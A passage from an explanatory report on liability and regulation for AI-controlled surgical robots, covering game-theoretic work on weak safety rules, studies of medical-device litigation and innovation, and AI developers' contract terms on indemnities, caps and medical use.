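In the example so far, each party decides whether to take one fixed precaution. In reality, the developer acts first and can choose how much safety work to leave to the device maker. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this as a game. A developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety. A downstream firm then adapts it for a particular use and may add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue. Before either firm acts, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

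In the simplest version, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally, each earns half a unit for each extra unit of safety. Each firm adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 without regulation. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

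Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach 0.40, less than the 0.50 the firms already achieve. The developer realises that it can spend nothing and leave the downstream firm to supply all 0.40, at a cost of 0.16. The downstream firm complies because its share of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes a small profit. The developer earns 0.20 with no costs, more than before. The rule has reduced safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

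With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the downstream firm makes the product less safe. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved on safety. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, unless it is so high that the firms give up. In an example from Laufer and his co-authors, where the firms also bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that in every game of this type where both firms get part of the revenue, some weak rule for the downstream firm makes the product less safe.

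In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues proved a similar result for firms that choose both safety and performance, if those firms would invest in both without regulation. In their simulations, letting the firms agree on a new split after learning about the rule did not solve the problem, but the problem never occurred when only the developer was regulated.

Suitable minimum safety levels for both firms can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to do more, because the downstream firm acts last. It would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had paid for its part, and the developer knows this.

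The game does not represent tort law, since nobody in it is injured or sues, and a firm pays a penalty for missing a standard, not for causing harm. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the work does not tell policymakers whether to use liability, audits, taxes or some other instrument. For a surgical robot, the closest match to the game's standard is probably FDA review, which focuses on the finished device. A negligence standard that applied only to the device maker would be similar in some ways. Strict liability is less similar because it sets no minimum level of safety that the developer could rely on the device maker to reach.

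Another important assumption is that the downstream firm can replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. A device maker may be unable to do this if it doesn't know how the model has changed. The gallbladder case should not be read as an example of the backfiring effect, because the developer made the robot pause less to gain speed, and nothing suggests that it was counting on a rule for device makers.

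### How often hospitals use the robot

Liability also affects how many robotic operations take place. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared the two rules partly on this basis. Under negligence, companies that take all three precautions owe nothing for the remaining injuries, so the price of an operation has to cover $1,200 of precautions but not the $4,000 of expected harm. Suppose using the robot is worth $3,000 more to the hospital than the next best treatment, before counting precautions or injuries. The hospital will use it, even though the total cost is $5,200. Under strict liability, the price also includes the expected harm, so the hospital chooses the other treatment.

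That seems to favour strict liability, but only if the other treatment is harmless. Strict liability for robots alone could push hospitals toward a more dangerous method, as could a compensation fund that covers only robots. With all three precautions, the robot injures 2 patients in every 1,000, compared with 3 for surgeons working by hand in the earlier example. Yet strict liability would raise the robot's price by $4,000 and leave the price of surgery by hand unchanged.

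But if only one party takes precautions, the robot's risk is at least 0.35% and patients would be safer with a surgeon. So the allocation of liability can determine whether the robot is worth using.

Shavell points out that negligence gives weak incentives to do things that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. A developer could meet every reasonable standard for testing its current model and still never look for a better way to recognise unusual anatomy.

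A developer might also leave the market. If each party pays a third, the developer expects to spend $300 on its precaution and $1,667 on compensation per operation, or $1,967 in total. If device makers will not pay that much for the model, the developer is better off not selling to them. In Galasso and Luo's analysis, a supplier whose product many industries need may abandon a small market with a high risk of lawsuits. Leaving hardly affects the supplier but seriously harms its former customers. Galasso and Luo think this could happen in AI and robotics, particularly where harm is hard to predict and many customers are start-ups that might go bankrupt. Finding out how common such withdrawals are requires studies of past changes in liability, not just theory.

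### Hiding information

A company that can hide its role in an injury has less reason to prevent one. Suppose each party is supposed to pay a third of the damages, but missing records let the developer avoid paying in 60% of cases. The developer's precaution then reduces the damages it expects to pay by $267 instead of $667, which is less than the $300 the precaution costs.

Shavell describes a standard remedy: raise damages to make up for the cases in which a company escapes payment. A company that pays in only 40% of cases would owe two and a half times the usual amount each time it pays. This is difficult in practice because courts rarely know how many cases a company has escaped. Higher damages also make losing the records more profitable, since each escape saves the company more money.

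A simpler rule would count missing records against whoever should have kept them. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or the company using the system controlled the logging. If courts drew adverse inferences from missing logs, as Berz suggests, device makers would have a good reason to record the model's commands, and developers would have a good reason to keep old versions of the model.

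Such an inference does not help if a company avoids creating the evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer's logs and risk assessments as evidence of whether it took reasonable care. It compares developers to a tugboat operator that failed to acquire the means of learning about a danger, and argues that ignoring warning signs in its own records weakens a developer's position. This is fair to the patient, but a company then creates evidence against itself whenever it runs a test and does not act on the result. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating risks is therefore strongest under negligence.

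Strict liability should reduce this problem. A company that pays whether or not it knew about a danger gains nothing by staying ignorant, and it may prevent some injuries by running the test. The gallbladder developer would have had a reason to try the new version on surgical recordings before releasing it. In the United States, however, the benefit would probably be smaller than in theory, because design claims usually require proof of a safer alternative, and the company's own tests are often the best evidence of one.

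## What past changes in liability did to device safety and innovation

In theory, liability makes companies more careful but can also drive a supplier out of a small, risky market. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have looked for both effects in the history of medical devices. Their three main studies cover liability for suppliers, device makers and doctors. None involves a robot controlled by an AI model.

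### The suppliers who left

After the jaw implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. Galasso and Luo report that DuPont spent over $40 million on its defence in ten years, although it had earned only a few thousand dollars from that material. In January 1993, DuPont told customers that there was now "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants", and gave them about a year to find other suppliers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

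Galasso and Luo quote a vice president of the device company Medtronic, who said in 1994 that certain well-established manufacturers had also refused to supply chips for implanted devices. A chip is a closer parallel to an AI model than Teflon is because, like a model, it processes information and goes into many kinds of product.

To find out how this affected new implants, Galasso and Luo counted US patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in almost 2,700 narrow classes of medical technology. They treated a class as an implant class if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and they left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits began. After 1990, the average implant class had 0.56 fewer patents a year than they would have expected from the change in other device classes, a shortfall of 36%.

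Implant patenting kept growing after 1990, but more slowly than patenting of other devices. The 36% figure for this shortfall comes from a 2019 draft, in which Galasso and Luo assumed that without the lawsuits, an implant class would have gained as many patents a year as any other class. But implant classes were smaller to begin with, so it may be fairer to expect the same percentage growth. When Galasso and Luo published the study in 2022, they called the effect large in the abstract but gave no percentage there. Their online appendix has results similar to the draft's under the original assumption. It also includes two models that compare percentage growth, which imply shortfalls of only about 14% and 27%, and the 14% estimate is statistically weak.

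The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of devices also fell for implants compared with other devices. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, had a shortfall of about 0.11 implant patents per class per year, while the shortfall for American companies was 0.34 larger. If patients had become afraid of implants, the two groups should have had similar shortfalls. Galasso and Luo also found no significant drop in the number of implant operations.

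In 1998, Congress passed an Act to protect suppliers of implant materials. The shortfall in American implant patents began to shrink in 2000 and was gone by 2002. The Act may have helped, but device companies had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better contracts, so the timing does not prove that the Act caused the recovery. Patenting did not later rise above its normal level to make up for the missing years, which suggests that many of the inventions were lost rather than delayed.

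Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. This estimate does not fully count the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Vitek's jaw implant was also an innovation, and surgeons liked it at first.

### Why a supplier that wins its cases may still leave

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a model of a supplier that sells the same product to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. The same reasoning can apply to an AI developer that charges device makers a fee for each operation. Suppose the highest fee each device maker would pay varies, spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If the developer has no costs per operation, its most profitable fee is $500, which half of the device makers accept. If each operation also adds $400 in expected liability, the most profitable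 fee rises to $700 and only 30% accept. Once the expected liability reaches $1,000, the developer cannot make a profit at any fee and leaves the market.

The expected liability in this model includes legal fees and the cost of uncertainty as well as damages. That explains how DuPont could win nearly all its cases and still decide to leave.

The model also predicts that leaving the market will hardly affect the supplier's own research. Consistent with this, Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in patents on the polymers used in implants, even at DuPont.

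A supplier leaves the medical market sooner if it has to charge all its customers the same price. Polymer suppliers rarely charged implant makers more, partly because buyers could get the same material through wholesalers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers knows who its customers are and can charge surgical companies more, which DuPont mostly could not do.

The implant study is the best evidence for holding the device maker alone liable, rather than making model developers share liability. But it also shows a weakness in how American law does this. The component supplier rule protected DuPont throughout, yet DuPont still stopped supplying implant makers, so developers might also need a quick way to get weak claims dismissed, like the one Congress created for implant suppliers.

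### What companies do while patients are suing them

The second study looks at lawsuits against device makers themselves. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They looked at 37 mass litigations, in which federal courts had sent similar lawsuits from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial. These involved 16 of the companies and more than 215,000 individual cases. For each company and each category of device, Galasso and Luo checked whether the company had applied to the FDA to sell a new product that year. (Galasso and Luo (2026) have since published the study in an economics journal.)

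In the categories that led to lawsuits, a company applied for at least one new product in 37% of the years without active litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that rate fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Other companies selling the same kind of device also introduced fewer new products, but the drop was about half as large. Applications returned to their earlier level from around the second year after the litigation ended. The sued companies did not cut back on new products in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

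One explanation is that companies are afraid to improve a product while patients are suing over it. A new design may look like an admission that the old one was defective, and states differ on whether a jury may hear about it. Galasso and Luo say that people in the industry confirmed this worry. If hundreds of patients sued because a surgical robot had no compulsory stop before each cut, the maker's lawyers might advise against adding one until the cases were over. Courts could reduce this fear by refusing to let juries treat a later improvement as evidence of a defect. Galasso and Luo also suggest that a fixed time limit for mass litigation could bring new products back sooner.

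A no-fault fund would avoid the problem more completely, since a patient would not need to prove a defect. However, the fund would have to replace lawsuits rather than exist alongside them.

### Hidden injury reports and the Riegel ruling

The 40% drop does not by itself prove that lawsuits delay new products, because an old and troublesome type of device might both attract lawsuits and be a poor candidate for further investment. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for events that made lawsuits more or less likely without otherwise affecting a company's plans.

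The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and lawyers search them for potential cases. But from 1999 to 2019, it let the makers of about 100 types of device send in summaries that it did not publish. The programme collected 5.8 million reports before Kaiser Health News revealed it in 2019. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, while unpublished reports made no difference. When they used the unpublished reports to isolate differences in litigation, they again found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products, and the effect was larger than in their main comparison.

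This test is imperfect because the companies partly chose which reports to send to the hidden programme. Galasso and Luo tried to account for this by considering whether a company was likely to have known about the programme, and got a similar result.

The other event was the 2008 *Riegel* decision, which protected devices with premarket approval from most state injury claims. Galasso and Luo compared these devices with unprotected high-risk devices, which the FDA had cleared through 510(k). After 2008, litigation over the approved devices fell relative to litigation over the cleared ones. Lawsuits over approved devices were also no longer followed by the usual drop in new products, perhaps because the remaining claims were more often about faulty manufacturing than about design, which gave companies less reason to delay new designs.

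These findings support one argument for preemption, since *Riegel* seems to have reduced lawsuits and the delays that come with them. But they do not show that patients were as safe afterwards, because Galasso and Luo did not directly measure the ruling's effect on injuries. Their other results give some reason for concern.

### Whether lawsuits led to safer devices

Devices that companies introduced during litigation had fewer reported problems than those they had introduced before it. They also had fewer reports of injury or death, and those reports made up a smaller share of the total. The improvement was even greater for devices introduced after the litigation ended. If lawsuits caused this improvement, a ruling that prevents lawsuits may also prevent some improvements in safety.

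The evidence on injuries is weaker than the evidence on new products because, as with the TruDi reports, nobody knows how often doctors used each device. The share of reports that involve injury or death is a better measure, but it could also fall because doctors stopped using the device on their sickest patients.

Galasso and Luo therefore also searched the companies' patents for words about safety or failure. During litigation, companies were more likely to file at least one such patent in the technology at issue, and such patents made up a larger share of their filings in that technology. Both measures returned to normal when the litigation ended. A word search is a rough method, but its results agree with the earlier evidence and do not depend on how many devices a company sold.

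The study supports the view that device makers should be liable. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo argue that some harm to sued companies is necessary to deter them from making defective products, and that their results ease worries about a widespread chilling effect. This seems a fair reading for large companies. But the sample consisted of leading manufacturers that could survive seven years of litigation, and many surgical robotics start-ups could not. The study also covered mass litigation, and a lawsuit by a single patient with an injured bile duct would put far less pressure on a company.

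### A test with simpler devices

In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a lower risk class. Some moved from Class II to Class I, so most new products of those types no longer needed FDA clearance. According to Rogers, this also took away a legal defence, because in the 1990s companies could often answer an injury claim by citing their compliance with the FDA's requirements.

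The number of serious adverse events fell even though regulation became lighter. The improvement came mainly from larger companies, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA moved another group of devices to lighter regulation after courts had already removed the defence. This makes it more likely that liability, rather than lighter regulation, produced the earlier improvement.

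These results are evidence against preemption, because companies seem to have become more careful when they lost legal protection. They also support requiring small companies to carry insurance, as long as insurers charge careful companies less. But the devices studied were simple and familiar, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers argues that early review is more useful when engineers are still discovering how a technology fails, and a surgical robot with a general-purpose model is at that stage. So the study supports allowing lawsuits in addition to FDA review, but not in place of it.

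### When doctors faced less liability

Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped what patients could collect for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. The third Galasso and Luo study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), compared patenting of medical instruments in states with and without these caps. Patenting was roughly 14% lower in states with caps, mostly after a delay of about five years. This is the opposite of what we would expect if liability discouraged innovation.

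Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer tools. Suppose an existing device gives the average patient a $7,000 benefit and has a 5% chance of a bad outcome, while a new one gives a $6,500 benefit and has a 2% chance. If each bad outcome costs the doctor $30,000 in legal costs, the existing device is worth $5,500 after subtracting the expected legal cost and the new one $5,900, so the doctor buys the new one. If a cap lowers the cost of a bad outcome to $10,000, the existing device is worth $6,500 and the new one $6,300. The doctor then keeps the existing device, so the inventor of the safer one loses a customer.

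A cap could also encourage some inventions, because it makes doctors more willing to try a device with larger benefits and larger risks. On average, the discouraging effect seems to have been stronger. The decline was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and there was no significant effect in dentistry or optics. Non-medical measuring instruments also showed no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the states with caps were becoming less inventive overall. The version that Galasso and Luo (2017) published in a law and economics journal reaches the same main conclusions.

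This study gives some support to the view that the clinician should be liable, and is a reason for caution about the AMA's proposal to shield physicians. It is also some evidence against Pasquale's argument that lawsuits against surgeons will not improve the products they use. But much of the effect came from practising doctors in the same state who invented devices themselves. A surgeon can design a better clip, or perhaps a simple guard for a robot's scissors, but cannot retrain a general-purpose model. Surgeons who want a safer model have to persuade a device maker, which may then have to persuade the developer.

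The study does not support the RISE Act's immunity for developers either. Doctors' liability may create demand for safer tools, but the data give no reason to exempt the companies that supply them from liability.

In a paper on prescription drugs that Galasso and Luo discuss, Eric Helland and colleagues argue that moving liability from doctors to manufacturers in a small state can increase sales of a harmful product. Doctors there have less to fear, while a manufacturer that charges one national price will not raise it much because of one small state. If a single state adopted the AMA's shield, its surgeons might use a risky robot more often while the robot's price stayed almost the same.

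### Why the studies disagree

In the implant study, more liability was associated with fewer inventions, but in the malpractice study it was associated with more. In an older study of large American companies in the 1980s, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore also found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. This correlation doesn't show that liability caused the spending, because companies that do more research may also sell riskier products, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that liability always discourages innovation.

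The responses probably differed because some parties had more to lose by leaving the market. Surgeons who fear lawsuits usually still want to operate, so they look for safer tools, and device companies still need devices to sell. According to Galasso and Luo, polymer suppliers earned only about $1 from implants for every $20,000 they earned from other industries. Giving up that income was cheaper than improving safety, particularly since the suppliers did not design the implants.

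The timing of lawsuits also matters. The malpractice study measured the effect of possible future lawsuits, which companies can still avoid by making safer products. The study of mass litigation measured the effect of lawsuits that had already begun, when a safer product could no longer prevent them and might help the plaintiffs.

### From polymers to models

Whether a model developer would behave like DuPont depends partly on how much it expects to earn from medicine. Nvidia has helped to build surgical versions of its robot model, which suggests that it sees more than a negligible market there. A developer can also reduce the risk, for example by testing an update on surgical recordings, whereas DuPont could not have made Teflon suitable for a jaw joint. Both differences make a developer more likely to respond to liability by improving its product instead of leaving the medical market.

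But a developer may be able to leave more quickly than DuPont, which gave its customers about a year. Some implant makers also stockpiled materials, which a device maker cannot do with a model that runs on the developer's servers. If the developer ends access, the robots may stop working unless the device maker has a replacement ready. A downloaded copy would keep working, though without further updates or help from the developer.

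Replacing the supplier may be easier than it was for implants, because several companies make general-purpose models and some publish theirs openly. But the device maker would have to repeat its surgical training and testing with the new model, and might need the FDA's permission before using it. A large company could perhaps afford this, but a start-up might run out of money before it finished.

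Researchers would also need different measurements. Patents were a reasonable measure of new implants, but a developer may keep its best training methods secret. Counting FDA applications would miss updates that a device maker can install under a change control plan. Better measures would include the number of patients robots injure per thousand operations, how many developers allow surgical use, and how long device makers take to fix a known fault.

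The European Union's new rules protect developers less than American law does, so they may help show whether the implant study's findings apply to AI. If developers begin refusing European surgical companies but keep supplying American ones, that would suggest the findings do apply. The comparison will be imperfect because many device makers sell in both places, and a developer might refuse a customer everywhere to avoid claims in Europe.

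## Contracts that move the loss between the parties

Before the gallbladder robot reached the operating room, the model developer, the device maker and the hospital would have signed contracts with one another. The patient was not a party to any of these contracts, so they cannot remove the patient's claim, but they can change who ultimately pays, whatever shares a jury has assigned.

### Indemnities and caps

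An indemnity is one party's contractual promise to cover another's liability, often including its legal costs. In the earlier illustration of a $2 million loss, the device maker owed $1 million, the developer and the hospital owed $400,000 each, and the surgeon owed $200,000. If the device maker had promised to indemnify the developer, it would pay $1.4 million and the developer would pay nothing. If the hospital had in turn promised to cover everything the device maker owed because of the robot, the hospital would pay $1.8 million. The patient would receive $2 million in either case.

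A cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement set the cap at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and a later version uses the same formula, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an automated summary. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also use this formula, and apply it to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Suppose the device maker had paid the developer $60,000 that year and then compensated the patient in full. It would normally claim $400,000 back from the developer, but a cap like Anthropic's could reduce that to $60,000 and leave the device maker bearing $1.34 million. The cap would not bind the hospital or the surgeon, because neither agreed to the developer's terms.

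Both caps are mutual, but they protect the developer much better than its customer when somebody is physically injured. Neither cap applies to indemnities, and both developers indemnify customers only against intellectual property claims. OpenAI's customer must indemnify it against any third-party claim related to the customer's application, which would include a surgical robot. After an injury, OpenAI could owe the device maker at most $60,000 unless it had been grossly negligent, while the device maker could owe OpenAI an unlimited amount.

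Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its rules. A developer with this clause might argue that the robot's camera images were inputs, so the device maker has to cover a claim that the model misread them. The device maker would reply that the clause covers only problems with the data itself, such as a breach of privacy.

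The broadest indemnity comes with a free model. Nvidia's open model licence (2025) requires users to cover "any claim by any third party" related to their use of the model, and generally bars them from recovering any damages from Nvidia. A newer Nvidia licence (2026) keeps both terms.

### What developers' terms say about medical devices

Developers' published terms range from a ban on medical devices to no restriction. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid any use that "requires clearance or approval from a medical device regulatory agency". Customers must also agree not to use Google's robot models for safety-critical work, and healthcare is the first example listed. Google's cloud platform has separate terms. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to testing with most preview models unless Google agrees otherwise in writing,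 so a large device maker might be able to negotiate an exception.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This disclaimer does not clearly ban medical use, and the terms make customers responsible for following the law if they use the services in healthcare. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations, though it tells them not to analyse medical images with it or rely mainly on its answers when making decisions about a patient.

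Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets requirements for customers who connect its models to surgical devices that can "cut, penetrate, or move instruments within a person's body" without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost, and any limits on force, speed or reach must work independently of the model. These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment carries them out. It is unclear whether the gallbladder surgeon's approval would count as a review, since the surgeon approved a target and not the movements toward it.

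The gallbladder robot could probably have met Anthropic's conditions, because it had a stop pedal and its maker could have built in force limits that the model cannot override. It would still have cut the wrong duct, because the conditions do not require a pause before an irreversible step.

Nvidia's terms depend on which model the device maker chooses. The model card for its surgical model, *GR00T-H*, limits it to research and development and rules out clinical deployment and patient care. But a newer version, *GR00T-H-N1.7*, is covered by Nvidia's open model licence, which permits commercial use and does not ban medical use. Nvidia warns on the *Safety & Security* page for its general robot model, N1.6, that it has not tested the model for uses that require functional safety, meaning that the system must respond safely when something fails. Anyone who uses it that way does so at their own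 risk.

The start-up Physical Intelligence released its robot model π0 for anyone to adapt to their own robots. According to documentation on Mintlify, its successor π0.5 is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. That licence doesn't restrict medical use and, unlike Nvidia's, doesn't require every user to indemnify the developer.

| Terms | Control of a surgical robot |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Forbidden |
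| OpenAI, service terms | Disclaimed, but not clearly forbidden |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Allowed under conditions |
| Nvidia, GR00T-H model card | Research only |
| Nvidia, open model licence | Commercial use allowed, with no medical ban |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.5 | No restriction on medical use |

A device maker cannot count on these terms staying the same. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described its high-risk requirements as applying to consumer-facing uses, such as legal, financial and employment advice. The current policy, which covers surgical devices, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Anthropic can change its commercial terms or end the contract with 30 days' notice.

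### Notice of model changes

In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers of an update only if the update "materially reduces" what the services can do. Under a similar clause, the developer in the gallbladder case would not have given notice, because it regarded fewer pauses as an improvement.

Kostakis Bouzoukas suggests stronger terms in *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that advises company boards on relying on another company's model. A buyer should get advance notice of changes, time to test them, a way to return to the old version, and access to the supplier's logs. Within one business day of a serious incident, the buyer should be able to establish what changed, who was affected and which safeguards failed.

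Suppose the gallbladder developer had promised to report any measured change in when the robot pauses. The developer would have broken that promise with its vague release note, and the device maker could have claimed damages. But a cap would limit the claim to $60,000, and many contracts also exclude indirect losses, which might rule out the claim. If the contract exempted this promise from both the cap and the exclusion, the device maker could try to recover its own $1 million share as well. The developer would reply that the missing stop before each cut was the device maker's fault.

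A full notice could also make the device maker pay more. If the developer had reported that the model paused less when similar objects lay close together, and the device maker had installed the update anyway, a jury might assign the developer's whole share to the device maker.

### Whether a disclaimer helps a developer that knows

If a customer breaks a ban on medical use, the developer can suspend the customer's access and, under terms like Anthropic's, demand an indemnity. The developer may keep those rights even if it has known about the surgical use for years, because Anthropic's terms include a common clause under which a delay in enforcing a right doesn't waive it. A court might still hesitate to enforce a ban that the developer had encouraged the customer to ignore.

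When a patient sues, the same disclaimer is only evidence of what the developer intended, and it should offer little protection if the developer knew about the surgical use. Such knowledge may be easy to prove. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open physical AI models for healthcare robotics* names two surgical robot companies, Moon Surgical and Rob Surgical, among the adopters of Nvidia's healthcare robotics technology. This would make it hard for Nvidia to argue that surgical use was unforeseeable, although it does not show that either company uses GR00T-H on patients.

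A disclaimer is also a poor warning, since an engineer learns nothing about pauses or similar objects from "not for medical use". DuPont had customers sign disclaimers but still had to defend itself for years, and it won its main appeal because of the component supplier rule. A developer therefore hardly needs a disclaimer in a court that follows Judge Bowman's ruling, and a disclaimer it never enforced should give it little protection in a court that agrees with Judge Heaney's dissent.

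A developer that investigates and cuts off surgical customers is in a much stronger position. This is practical if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

Detailed conditions like Anthropic's carry a different risk. A patient's lawyers could argue that a developer that sets safety rules for surgical devices expects such uses and has helped to design the robot. The point about expected use is fair, but the point about design seems weak, because general rules for all customers are closer to technical advice, which does not count as substantial participation under the component supplier rule.

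### Legal limits on these clauses

Companies cannot use contracts to avoid liability for their worst conduct. A California statute voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied it to a clause that limited damages without excluding them entirely. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and Anthropic applies its liability cap only as far as the law allows. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and Nvidia acknowledges that the law may make it pay for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

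The gallbladder developer was at most ordinarily careless, so the more relevant limit is that many states enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract makes that intention very clear. Delaware, whose law governs Nvidia's licences, is one of them. Nvidia's clause covers any claim related to the user's use of the model but does not mention Nvidia's own negligence. If the gallbladder developer had used the same wording, a court might refuse to move the developer's $400,000 share to the device maker.

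A hospital could also ask the patient to sign away the right to sue, but American courts rarely enforce such releases for medical treatment. In a leading 1963 case, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had required for admission, reasoning that a patient who needs care is in no position to bargain.

### The standoff between hospitals and AI companies

Hospitals and AI companies disagree about what their contracts should say about responsibility. At a New York conference in October 2026, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said the standoff concerned both responsibility for AI agents and control over them. According to Tanner, Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is liable if an AI tool harms a patient. As earlier sections explain, the companies behind the tool may be liable too. Health systems told the coalition that they were deeply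 concerned about using agents where the risks are high, and particularly feared that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

Anderson was talking about software agents, and Tanner's article does not quote any AI company's side of the dispute. But the disagreement would be much the same for a surgical robot. A hospital does not want to be liable for decisions it cannot inspect, nor does a developer want liability for what happens in a hospital it does not control.

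Few published purchasing terms seem to exist that might settle who bears the loss. A presentation by the coalition CHAI describes a public registry of standard model cards for hospitals buying AI, backed by 36 health systems and AI companies. Vendors are to share as much as they can without giving away intellectual property. A model card could help a hospital choose a robot, but it would not settle who pays for an injury. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that CHAI's founding partners include both hospitals and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the coalition may find it difficult to agree on terms that would.

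### Why bargaining may fail

A small device maker usually has to accept a developer's standard terms or find another model, so it has little chance to negotiate around a poor legal rule. Big customers can sometimes negotiate, but their contracts are rarely public, so the published terms probably make developers look less flexible than they are.

Even a developer willing to share the losses may earn too little from the customer to justify it. In the earlier example, with every precaution in place, the remaining injuries cost $4,000 per operation on average. A device maker whose robots perform 1,000 operations a year would expect $4 million in losses. If the developer accepted a fifth of that, it would expect to pay $800,000 a year to a customer that brings in $60,000. It would have to raise its fees more than tenfold or refuse to share the losses.

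The parties also lack the information to agree on a price, since each knows things about the robot that the other doesn't. A device maker may insist on an indemnity because it knows its robot is dangerous, so the developer has reason to distrust the customers who want one most. And no one can calculate a reliable injury rate for a version of the model that no hospital has used yet.

A thinly funded device maker creates the opposite problem, because it may agree to any terms. A start-up with $200,000 loses little by promising to cover a $2 million claim that it could never pay. Suppose the gallbladder device maker had given the developer such a promise and then gone bankrupt, with its $200,000 going to the patient. Under joint and several liability, the developer and the hospital would each pay $720,000 and the surgeon $360,000, and the developer would recover nothing under its indemnity.
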